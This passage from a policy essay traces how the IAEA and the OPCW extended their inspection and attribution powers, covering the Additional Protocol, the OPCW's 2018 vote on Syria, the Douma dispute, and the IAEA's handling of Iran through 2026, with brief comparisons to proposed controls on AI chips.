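In December 1993 the secretariat presented a reform plan, called Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to take two years. Officials put measures they believed the existing agreements already allowed into Part 1, and measures that needed new consent into Part 2. The IAEA told its members that anything beyond the existing agreements required "additional undertakings by the States concerned".

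Environmental sampling, the most important new technique, fell partly into each group. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory tests the dust for particles of uranium and plutonium. Uranium enriched beyond what the operator declared leaves traces that are very hard to clean away. In Part 1 the secretariat proposed sampling only where inspectors already had access, beginning with enrichment plants and hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material). The agency also tested unannounced inspections at a Swedish fuel factory and installed cameras with a satellite link to Vienna in a Swiss nuclear store. It asked governments about closed plants and about plants that had been built but never received nuclear material.

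The authority for Part 1 was fairly weak. The secretariat decided for itself that it had the power, and in June 1995 the Board only "took note" of the plan and urged states to cooperate. Rockwood describes taking note as a neutral acknowledgement, not an approval. States could not opt out, but they could be slow. The secretariat sent 59 states and two regional organisations a questionnaire about their accounting systems and had 25 answers by the end of July 1996, according to its next progress report, also called *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996). Part 1 served the founding purpose and probably stayed within the agreements, but the secretariat gained from its own reading of the law.

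The secretariat took much more care to get consent for Part 2. It circulated two discussion drafts, changed the text after governments complained about the burden, and in 1996 submitted a draft to a committee open to all members. Representatives of 61 states went through it article by article. The Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Each state decides whether to conclude its own protocol, and the new rules do not apply to a state without one.

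### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA "a more complete picture of a state's overall nuclear program", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (*Additional Protocol*, 2021). A state that accepts it must declare its uranium mines, the workshops that make parts for enrichment plants, every building on a nuclear site, and its exports of specialised equipment. The state must also declare research on making or reprocessing nuclear fuel, even if it uses no nuclear material.

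Inspectors can then go beyond the strategic points. They may enter any building on a nuclear site and visit the mines, workshops and laboratories on the wider list, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They may take environmental samples in all these places, and may ask to visit an undeclared place to resolve a question about it. But under the protocol a state may hide commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question, and inspectors may not sample air, soil and water across a whole region until the Board approves the method.

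States that accept the protocol can also gain from it. Once the agency has checked a state's wider declarations, it can reach what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state is in peaceful use, and then relax its routine checks. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor using low-enriched uranium, which the agency could inspect once a year instead of four times if it were sure the state had no secret plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel.

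At the end of 2024, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, 47 had only the comprehensive agreement, and four had neither, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines added a protocol in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in 2026, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That makes 140 states with both. In 2025, the agency had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. Algeria signed a protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

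The Board was less gentle with states that have hardly any nuclear material. These states can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections. In 2005 the Board decided that the original protocol was a weakness and approved a stricter version. It could not impose the new text, so each state had to agree to the change. But the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep the old version, so they lose the yearly statement they used to receive that their nuclear material was in peaceful use. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had the old version. This step had better authority than Part 1 and served the same purpose.

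### The dispute over judging whole countries

In 2001 the agency began writing a separate inspection plan for each country that had earned the broader conclusion. Until then it had applied much the same checklist to similar plants everywhere. Analysts worked out the routes by which a given country could get material for a bomb, and inspectors concentrated on the most important steps along them. The analysts used the country's declarations, inspection results, satellite images, trade data and, in a few cases, information from other governments. The secretariat called this the state-level concept and said in 2010 that it would extend the approach to all states.

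Russia attacked the plan at a Board meeting in June 2012, which shocked some of those present. *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012) sets out the objections. Russia thought that judging states by their individual features would be subjective, and it disliked the use of foreign intelligence. It also complained of double standards, because the agency had pursued Iran but made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea, whose scientists had secretly enriched uranium with a laser. Some governments suspected that the agency would use the concept to extend its reach in countries that had not accepted the protocol. Russia also wanted the Board to approve the concept, but the secretariat held that it alone decided how to carry out inspections.

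Most of the people Hibbs spoke to thought the real quarrel was about Russia's relations with the West. As a nuclear power, Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, and it had supported the earlier reforms. *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014) adds that Vladimir Putin had told his ambassadors in July 2012 to defend Russian interests more vigorously, and that senior staff from American government laboratories and agencies had guided much of the new method. Russia had also given the agency intelligence when it suited Moscow, including information in 2002 that supported the agency's doubts about American claims that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. But Hibbs thought Russia's questions were good and that the agency had to answer them, whatever the motive for asking.

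The agency took two years to answer them. The General Conference asked for an explanation in September 2012, and the director-general, Yukiya Amano, replied with 11 pages the following August. Members wanted more, so the secretariat held six technical meetings with them and in August 2014 published the IAEA's 61-page *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Amano promised that the concept would not create new rights or obligations for states or the agency, or change the meaning of existing ones. It would not substitute for the protocol, and counting nuclear material would remain the core of the work. The document limited officials to six factors in tailoring a plan, including the kind of agreement a state had, its nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. The secretariat would consult each state on its plan. It already had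 plans for 53 states and would gradually write them for the rest.

The Board took note of the document without holding the approval vote that Russia had demanded. The secretariat kept its method, though the document set limits that critics could later cite against it. This step had the weakest authorization of any in the agency's history, because the secretariat designed, extended and explained the concept without the Board ever approving it. No state could decline to be judged this way, but the power involved was small compared with the protocol's, since inspectors gained no new right to enter any building. Russia was still asking pointed questions at an agency symposium that October, and Hibbs (2020) described Washington and Moscow as having drifted apart on nuclear verification for about a decade.

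### Nuclear security and safety

The agency's work on nuclear security (protection against theft and sabotage) grew without any mandate in the Statute. In the 1970s officials realised that counting nuclear material was little use if a thief could carry it off, and in 1980 governments agreed a convention on protecting it. According to Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, smuggling after the Soviet collapse and the attacks of 11 September 2001 then led the agency into training, databases, written guidance and expert missions. Many developing countries resisted this growth, and an amendment strengthening the convention came into force only in 2016.

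The founders did not write this task down, and by that test alone it looks like mission creep. But keeping nuclear material away from bomb-makers is close to the Statute's purpose, and a judge applying the loose presumption of the 1962 *Certain Expenses* opinion would almost certainly allow it. States also choose whether to invite the expert missions. The work has given the agency influence and a larger budget, but no power to compel anyone.

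The agency's powers over nuclear safety developed in almost the opposite way. The Statute tells the agency to set safety standards, and in the 1950s governments expected its inspectors to check that plants met them. The agency dropped that aim in the 1970s because no treaty obliged states to accept such checks. Its staff had sought binding standards since the 1960s, but the Board never agreed. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to new safety conventions, but these gave the agency no right to make rules or inspect. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the secretariat proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews. Hibbs reports that powerful states defeated the idea.

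The defeat suggests that ambitious staff cannot extend an agency's powers very far by themselves. IAEA officials wanted more authority over safety for decades, and they could cite their mandate and two reactor disasters. They failed because governments with large nuclear industries did not want outside regulators. They got more power over nuclear safeguards after Iraq because the leading states wanted it too.

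Voluntary reviews can still become hard to refuse. Western governments that sell reactors routinely urge countries new to nuclear power to invite the agency's reviewers before the first plant is finished, and if a government declines, its own public may ask what it is hiding. In *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Findlay (2020) warns that bodies that keep increasing their influence may exceed their mandates and intrude on their members' sovereignty, but also thinks they should fulfil their existing mandates as creatively as they can.

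### Whether consent to the protocol was real

Critics can object that consent to the protocol was only nominal. Joyner points out that the United States led the campaign on the Board for a wider reading of the old agreements, and suppliers later pressed states to accept the protocol. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed letting only countries that had signed it import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. The United Arab Emirates accepted it as a condition of American exports in a 2009 agreement. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has also normally required it of buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, the most sensitive kind. The European Union now calls the comprehensive agreement and the protocol together the "current verification standard", which makes a state without the protocol seem to fall short. Brazil opposes treating a voluntary measure as the standard,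 according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace.

Many states resisted the pressure to adopt the protocol. Nearly three decades after the Board approved it, about a quarter of the states without nuclear weapons still have none in force. Brazil enriches uranium without one. Egypt has none either, though Russia is building four large power reactors there. Bush's proposal never became a general rule, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group accommodated Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other's nuclear plants. The draft conclusions of the NPT's 2022 review conference described the protocol as "the sovereign decision of any State". Russia blocked the document for an unrelated reason, its references to the war in Ukraine.

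Poorer members also had bargaining power. Rich states wanted more inspections, and poorer ones wanted help with nuclear medicine, farming and power, so they agreed to let the two budgets grow together. According to Hibbs, between 1970 and 1994 the annual budget for nuclear safeguards rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the fund for technical help rose from about $5 million to about $50 million. Some participants thought the deal cynical, but poorer members could make it only because they had a choice.

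Countries that wanted to buy enrichment technology therefore had the least freedom to refuse the condition, because the few sellers had agreed on it. A country that wanted only reactors could usually find another seller. Buyers of advanced AI chips under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would have as little choice as the buyers of enrichment technology.

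## How the OPCW came to name the users of chemical weapons

The IAEA's members mostly extended its inspections through agreements that each state could refuse. The OPCW gained its most disputed power in a single vote in June 2018, when a majority of those voting told its secretariat to find out who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Syria, a member, voted against.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention asked for

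The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Members must declare the stocks and chemical plants that OPCW staff inspect. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, though no member ever has.

The drafters also provided for investigations of alleged use, which begin at a member's request. Inspectors take samples, interview victims and report the facts. Under paragraph 26 of the rules for these investigations, their report must include any information they find that might identify the origin of the weapons. The drafters did not say whether inspectors could also name the user.

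### The investigations in Syria

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Under threat of American and French air strikes, Syria joined the Convention that autumn and gave up its declared arsenal, but reports of gas attacks soon resumed. In 2014 the director-general sent a fact-finding mission under an agreement with the Syrian government. The mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon and which chemical it was, but not who was responsible.

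In August 2015 the UN Security Council filled that gap with a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN, and ordered all parties in Syria to cooperate with it. Its investigators blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and the Syrian state for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also blamed the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIL) for two attacks with mustard agent.

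Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the mechanism on 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, arguing that the Council should read the report first. In November it vetoed two more attempts within 24 hours, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, and the mandate lapsed. The fact-finding mission continued to confirm attacks, but nobody had the authority to say who was responsible. The then director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, called this a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in an attack on the city of Douma, and Russia vetoed an American proposal for new investigators three days later.

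### The vote of June 2018

Eleven governments, including Britain, then asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, and a third of the members backed the request. Under the Convention, members should decide by consensus if they can. If they cannot, the chair must delay the vote for 24 hours and try to broker an agreement. After that, a decision needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which excludes those who abstain.

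Britain's draft passed by 82 votes to 24 on 27 June, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). It needed 71 votes, two-thirds of those cast. Members had already rejected five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. Another 26 states abstained on the draft, according to the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Russia complained that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. That was true, but the voting rule did not count members who abstained or were absent.

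Some of the 24 opponents were defending Syria, but India had voted against all five amendments and still opposed the final text. It objected to the hurry and to the break with consensus, and said the decision would give the director-general "unprecedented and unchecked powers".

In the OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, members told the secretariat to identify the perpetrators in Syria in cases where the fact-finding mission had found that use was likely and the joint mechanism had not issued a report. They also allowed the director-general to help any member that asked for experts to investigate an attack on its own territory. For the rest of the world, they only endorsed the principle that investigators should identify those responsible.

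### The legal case against the decision

Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, makes the fullest case that the decision was unlawful. He starts from the ruling in the WHO case that even a properly conducted vote cannot add to an organization's powers under its founding treaty.

He accepts that Article VIII(1), which gives the OPCW the broad task of ensuring that members implement the Convention, might cover attribution. But he argues that each organ also needs its own authority. Article VIII(37) and (38) task the secretariat with verification and assistance, and Article VIII(40) requires it to pass unresolved doubts about compliance to the Executive Council. The Conference instead handed the question of compliance back to the secretariat. He thinks the Conference could arguably have set up its own inquiry, since Article VIII(21)(f)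 lets it create subsidiary organs.

He then argues that the power to verify does not imply the power to attribute, because verification tests whether a state has told the truth about the weapons it possesses, while attribution concerns what its forces did in a war. He also says the majority was trying to take over a Security Council task to get around the veto, although the OPCW lacked the Council's power to compel cooperation. He concludes that members need not cooperate with the investigators, pay for them or accept their findings.

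Russia went further and claimed that attribution was part of the Security Council's exclusive right to coerce states. Orakhelashvili disagrees, since establishing responsibility is not enforcement. Russia also insisted that a new function required an amendment under Article XV. A single negative vote can defeat an amendment, so requiring one would have given Syria a veto over the investigation of its own conduct.

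### The legal case for it

The decision's supporters relied on Article VIII(19), which lets the Conference decide any matter within the scope of the Convention, and Article VIII(20), which requires it to promote the Convention's purpose and review compliance. They also cited paragraph 26, on the origin of weapons, and used similar wording for the secretariat's new task of reporting information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the chemical weapons.

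The supporters have the stronger argument about the secretariat. Article VIII(37) also requires it to carry out "those functions delegated to it by the Conference". Orakhelashvili quotes these words but does not explain why they don't settle the question. If the Conference could inquire into an attack itself, it could presumably delegate the inquiry. His distinction between possession and use is also weak, because the Convention bans use and provides a procedure for investigating it.

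Paragraph 26 is narrower than the supporters needed. It covers clues that inspectors happen to find about where a weapon came from, during an investigation that a member has requested. The new investigators defined perpetrators as everyone directly or indirectly involved in an attack, so they could look well beyond the source of the chemicals, to pilots and commanders. The decision was probably lawful, but mainly because the Conference has wide general powers.

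Orakhelashvili's complaint about control is harder to answer. He calls the decision a blank cheque and asks what would happen if the secretariat got a case wrong. The finding would stand unless members rejected it by consensus or a two-thirds vote.

### What the investigators found

The new director-general, Fernando Arias, set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. Anthony (2020) explains in *Strengthening Global Regimes*, a SIPRI study, that 33 incidents qualified and the team chose nine to start with. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", roughly what police need for a lawful arrest. The team cannot convict anyone or formally rule that a state has broken the Convention; that ruling is up to the member states.

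Its first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine, which hit a hospital. The second blamed the air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018 that affected at least 12 people, according to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021). The third dealt with Douma, and the fourth, in 2024, blamed ISIL for a mustard attack on Marea in September 2015.

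President Bashar al-Assad's government refused to help with any of these inquiries. The team relied on interviews, laboratory tests, satellite images and information from other governments, which made it easier for Russia to call its work biased. After Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave the team full access to the country for the first time. In its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people whom it could name. The new government has its own reasons to blame Assad, but the evidence also included witnesses and a cylinder that the OPCW had held since 2017.

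### The dispute over Douma

The fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma. In an internal assessment that leaked two months later, the OPCW engineer Ian Henderson thought people had more likely placed the two gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. If Henderson was right, someone had probably staged the attack to incriminate Assad.

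In November 2019 WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector complained that managers had distorted a draft of the mission's interim report. The inspector thought the samples contained too little of the chlorine compounds to support the draft's conclusion, and that the victims' symptoms did not match chlorine exposure. Russia raised both complaints at a meeting of Security Council members in January 2020. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, whom the United States had forced out in 2002, also wanted the dissenters to be heard.

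Arias stood by the mission's conclusions. In February 2020 the OPCW published the results of an inquiry into the leaks. The inquiry found that Henderson had not belonged to the mission and had worked without all the evidence, and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis. Arias said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. But Henderson had examined the cylinders in Douma, and the inquiry dealt with breaches of confidentiality, not with whether his engineering was sound.

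The identification team examined the engineering again. In January 2023 the OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. One had ruptured on the roof of an apartment building and released gas that killed 43 people whom the team could name, according to its coordinator. The team considered the claim that the attack was staged and found nothing concrete to support it. After Assad fell, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had forced them to deny the attack.

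The evidence for a helicopter attack is now strong. But the OPCW investigated the attack, the leaks and then the attack again itself, although an outside panel could have judged the dissenters' case in 2019. Governments that already rejected the team's mandate could therefore portray the whole matter as a cover-up. SWP (2018), a German foreign policy institute, had warned that the new task risked politicising the secretariat. The leaked documents show how damaging an ordinary scientific disagreement becomes once an organisation assigns blame, though they do not show that a government dictated the findings.

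### Syria's suspension and return

In July 2020 the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places involved in the Ltamenah attacks. It also ordered inspections twice a year at two airbases. Anthony saw this as a possible step towards compulsory access beyond what the Convention envisages, since inspectors normally visit only declared sites unless a member demands a challenge inspection.

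Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office. The vote was 87 in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions, according to The Trench, a website on chemical disarmament. No member had received this penalty before. The suspension had a much firmer legal basis than the attribution decision, because Article XII(2) expressly lets the Conference suspend a state's rights if the state fails to correct a compliance problem by a set deadline. Syria could still attend meetings and still had all its duties as a member.

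Assad's successors let inspectors visit suspected sites and gave them documents. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). This confirmed the secretariat's long-standing doubts about Syria's declaration.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Under the 2021 decision, Syria had to complete every required measure first, but 19 of the secretariat's 26 questions were still open (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). The Conference had made the restoration possible in November 2025 by letting the Council take account of progress, and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). Investigations of past attacks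 continue. Members were sensibly flexible towards a cooperative government, but they also showed that a majority can relax a penalty as freely as it can impose one.

### What a majority can and cannot settle

The attribution decision clearly served the purpose of the Convention, whose founders wanted to "exclude completely" the use of chemical weapons. It had less authority than a treaty or a consensus decision, but far more than an instruction from the secretariat. Syria could keep the investigators out but could not stop them from naming it as a user of chemical weapons, and their findings led to its suspension. Because Syria never gave fresh consent, the decision counts as mission creep, even though it served the founding purpose and was probably lawful.

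Supporters can reply that every member accepted the two-thirds rule when it joined. That is a good answer when a majority uses powers already in the treaty, such as telling the secretariat what to investigate, publishing the results, spending the common budget or imposing a penalty that the treaty provides. But consent to a voting rule cannot justify a power that the treaty does not contain, and the reply is much harder to defend if a state could lose something vital in a vote. Syria lost some voting rights and offices, while a country that lost its access to advanced chips by the same rule could lose its whole AI industry.

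The vote could not force its opponents to cooperate. The investigators had no power to enter Syria by force, and Russia still refused to recognise the decision. Opponents also had to help pay for the team, because members lose their vote if they fall two years behind with their contributions. Members also fought over budgets, and Russia tried and failed to block funding in 2019. A South African official told Anthony that Syria would never agree to a fact-finding mission that also assigned blame. Smaller states without intelligence services had valued fact-finding missions as a way to judge the great powers' conflicting accounts.

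The new power has not spread beyond Syria. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), Arias said that a general authority to identify perpetrators had been "out of the question" in 2018, and that members would have to decide on any other country case by case. When Germany asked for help after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, OPCW experts identified the type of nerve agent, and the French and German governments assigned blame. The OPCW has also found riot-control gas in samples from the Ukrainian front without saying who used it. No majority has yet voted to investigate a state as powerful as Russia.

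## Politicisation and the IAEA's Iran file

Russia accused the OPCW's investigators of bias, and Iran has made much the same complaint about the IAEA for two decades. Both governments use the word "political" loosely. An accurate finding is politicised only if somebody put alliances ahead of the evidence, and it is not enough that the accused state's enemies welcome it.

### Where politics can enter

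Politicisation can happen in three ways, and each needs its own test. Inspectors can slant their findings, governments on the governing board can vote with their allies, and states can misuse an honest finding afterwards.

The findings should be judged by whether inspectors treat like cases alike. If they report a gram of undeclared uranium in a hostile state, they should also report a gram in a friendly one, and they should publish results that help an accused state as readily as results that hurt it.

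A vote is politicised when governments follow their alliances rather than the evidence. If the case against a state grows stronger while support for acting on it shrinks, members are probably voting on something else. But whether a state has broken its agreement is a legal question, while whether to negotiate, wait or punish is a political choice on which governments can honestly differ. The IAEA's members have never properly separated the two. Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that neither the Board of Governors nor the General Conference has ever agreed on a definition of non-compliance.

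For the use of findings, the test is whether a government cites the whole of a report, including the parts that weaken its case.

### Israel's credentials, 1982

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad, where IAEA inspectors had found nothing wrong. The Board condemned Israel within a week, and in September the General Conference suspended the agency's technical help to Israel. A year later Arab states challenged the Israeli delegation's credentials, the documents showing that a government has sent its delegates. Nobody seriously doubted that Israel had sent them, but the Conference rejected the credentials by 41 votes to 39.

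The Conference treated similar cases differently when it voted against Israel in 1982. Iranian jets had bombed the same Iraqi research centre in September 1980, and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr several times, yet both countries kept their seats. The Conference had used the same procedure against South Africa's apartheid government in 1979. After the 1982 vote the United States, the agency's largest contributor, walked out and withheld its contributions until the agency confirmed in February 1983 that Israel was still a full member. The politicisation was confined to the voting, and no inspector changed a finding.

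### The first finding against Iran

In November 2003 the secretariat reported that Iran had hidden work on uranium enrichment for 18 years. It added that it had so far found no evidence linking the hidden work to a weapons programme, which angered American officials. The breaches were clear, but the Board avoided the word "non-compliance" for almost two years. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep the matter at the IAEA while they negotiated with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment.

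In August 2005 Iran restarted a uranium conversion plant and the talks broke down. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance, with India voting in favour, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005). The Board did not yet report the case to the Security Council. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director-general, was encouraged that members thought there was still room to negotiate, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA BoG Refers Iran … Kinda* (2005). The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, and Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) lists Russia and China among the votes in favour. Iran then stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following voluntarily.

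The evidence about Iran's past breaches had changed little since 2003, so when the Board declared them depended on diplomacy, which helped Iran at first and hurt it later.

### Uranium at undeclared sites

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. As part of the deal, the IAEA's Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons research, although Iran had not answered every question. Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Israeli agents had taken Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse, and that year Israel pointed the IAEA to suspicious sites. Inspectors found traces of uranium at three undeclared sites and judged Iran's explanations "technically not credible", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

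The Board censured Iran repeatedly. When it did so in June 2024, two sites, Turquzabad and Varamin, were still unexplained, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* records that by November 2024 members were also complaining that Iran withheld early designs of new plants and that uranium was missing from the accounts of metal experiments in the late 1990s. Iran meanwhile enriched some of its uranium to 60 per cent. The 2015 deal had set a limit of 3.67 per cent, and weapons use uranium enriched to roughly 90 per cent.

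On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. France, Britain, Germany and the United States had proposed the resolution, according to the Associated Press (2025). American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Muscat that Sunday, SpaceWar reported. A diplomatic source told Dawn that envoys in Vienna saw the resolution as part of an American maximum-pressure campaign to get a deal. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June.

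### Iran's accusations and the agency's replies

In late June, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Its stated reasons were safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency's remaining inspectors left in early July. Iranian officials also accused Grossi, the director-general, of partiality and double standards, and of writing a biased report that Western governments used to obtain the June vote.

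Grossi replied that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. He also said in a television interview during the bombing that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. But he did not condemn Israel or the United States by name.

Iran's complaint about silence is more justified against the Board than against Grossi. A director-general has no authority to judge a member's use of force, whereas the Board had condemned Israel within a week of its attack in 1981. In 2025 the Board condemned nobody, and one of the attackers this time was the United States, the IAEA's largest contributor. That September Iran withdrew a draft General Conference resolution against attacks on nuclear sites. Diplomats said the United States had threatened to cut its funding to the agency if the resolution passed.

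Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo that month on steps to restore inspections. Within weeks Britain, France and Germany had brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution. *Anti-Iran resolution passed at IAEA BoG* (2025), published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, called it "Western-Israeli-backed". Iran then declared the Cairo agreement dead. In 2022 it had similarly answered a censure by removing 27 of the agency's cameras. The Board's votes have often led to inspectors losing some of their access, and Iran could always blame the Board for the loss.

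### The 2026 war and the referral

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again. In June the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it. A Western diplomat said the aim was to keep up diplomatic pressure, according to AM 920 The Answer's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*. Iran's mission in Vienna replied that "warmongers" had turned the agency into their instrument, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*.

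The two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But inspections did not resume at the bombed sites, and by early September American and Iranian forces were exchanging strikes again.

On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Two days earlier, Grossi had told reporters that his job would continue "irrespective of the resolution", according to AFP's *IAEA head urges Iran to reengage as western powers seek UN referral* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" that damaged confidence in the agency's impartiality, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Russia, China and Iran argued in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising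 a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The legal objection to referral is weak, because the Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. Members can more fairly be accused of politics for delaying the report. The Board took about four months to report its finding in 2005–06 and fifteen months in 2025–26, the two referrals compared by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

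Iran's foreign ministry also argued that any non-compliance resulted from the attacks. That is wrong about the original finding, which came before the war and concerned the uranium traces (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The argument is stronger in the later dispute over access, since Israel and the United States did wreck the buildings that inspectors want to enter. Najafi said that safe access was "materially impossible". The four Western governments replied in November that, according to Grossi, no technical reason prevented access.

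The Security Council met on 27 October, but the referral was largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. In December Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

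### Did the inspectors slant their findings?

Critics point first to money. *The Watchdog on a Leash*, from the research centre of Turkey's state broadcaster, TRT World Research Centre, traces the agency's politicisation to American funding and diplomatic control. But the inspectors have repeatedly published results that Washington did not want. Langenbach's briefing on the September 2005 vote notes that the secretariat had just reported sampling results that tended to support Iran's explanation that most of the highly enriched uranium particles came from foreign equipment. In May 2025, less than two weeks before the Board's vote, the secretariat reported that it had no credible indications of a continuing, undeclared weapons-related programme.

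The secretariat also reported comparable breaches by two of America's friends, South Korea and Egypt, but the Board found neither country in non-compliance. The South Korean laser experiments that Russia complained about in 2012 had produced only a fraction of a gram of enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Egypt had also done undeclared experiments. Libya had bought equipment and a design for a bomb. The Board found it in non-compliance in 2004, but reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only" (Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

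South Korea had disclosed its experiments, which were tiny, and Libya had given up its programme, while Iran had spent years hiding a large one. Those differences justify a milder response, but they don't explain why the Board did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance. In *Safeguards, Strategic Behavior, and Great Power Competition*, Rotte, Alberty and colleagues (2026) studied the same four countries and concluded that alliance politics may hamper the agency. They worry most about great powers shielding a partner that cheats, a kind of politicisation that Iran's complaints leave out.

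A subtler bias remains in the choice of places to inspect. The IAEA has had more help looking for breaches by Iran than by most other states, because Iran's enemies have large intelligence services and strong reasons to help. Israel suggested the sites, but inspectors took their own samples, and the findings about Iran look accurate. Israel itself has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it faces no such inquiry.

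### What the votes followed

The Board often votes by a show of hands and does not officially record how each member voted, so most of what outsiders know about the votes comes from diplomats.

| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Iran Watch |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Iran Watch |
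| November 2022 | Censure | 26 | 2 | 5 | The Iran Primer |
| June 2024 | Censure | 20 | 2 | 12 | The Iran Primer |
| November 2024 | Censure | 19 | 3 | 12 | The Iran Primer |
| June 2025 | Finds non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 | Associated Press |
| November 2025 | Censure | 19 | 3 | 12 | Tabnak |
| June 2026 | Demands access and a uranium declaration | 21 | 3 | 10 | AM 920 The Answer |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Geo News |

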